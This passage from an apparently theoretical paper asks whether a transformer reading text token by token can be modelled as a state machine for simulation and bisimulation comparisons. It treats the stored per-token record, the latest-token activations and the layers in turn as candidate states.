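Suppose a trained network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stores intermediate results for each token to use later. We can treat the network as a state machine whose state is the whole record of these results. The next-state function adds the results for the new token, and the output function calculates the next prediction. The state has no fixed size because the record grows with every token.

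Such a machine closely resembles the history machine because it keeps an entry for each token, so there is no reason to expect two different texts to lead to the same state. If they never do, exact simulation gives the same answers as for the history machine, and we could predict them without running the test. A transformer that keeps only its last 20 tokens does merge some histories, but only because it drops old tokens, not because it has learned that a distinction is irrelevant.

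Researchers often examine the activity at the latest token instead, which has a fixed size and can be nearly the same after different texts. But this activity isn't a state in the required sense, because the network also uses the stored record to calculate the next token's activity. Two texts could produce the same activity now and different activity after the same next token. The matrices that Schiffman fitted from one token to the next therefore describe a regularity in the activity, not the transformer's next-state function.

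We can also count each layer of a transformer as a step, with the activity at all positions as the state. The text sets the starting state. The layers then run in a fixed sequence, each applying its own update function to the state the previous layer produced, without further input. The theory behind Congruity similarly describes a network as a chain in which each layer depends only on the one before.

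If each layer is treated as a transition, simulation compares how two transformers process a single text, not how they update a memory as new inputs arrive. The standard definition matches transitions one to one, so it doesn't fit two networks with different numbers of layers. A comparison would have to let one layer correspond to several, just as stuttering bisimulation lets one transition correspond to several.
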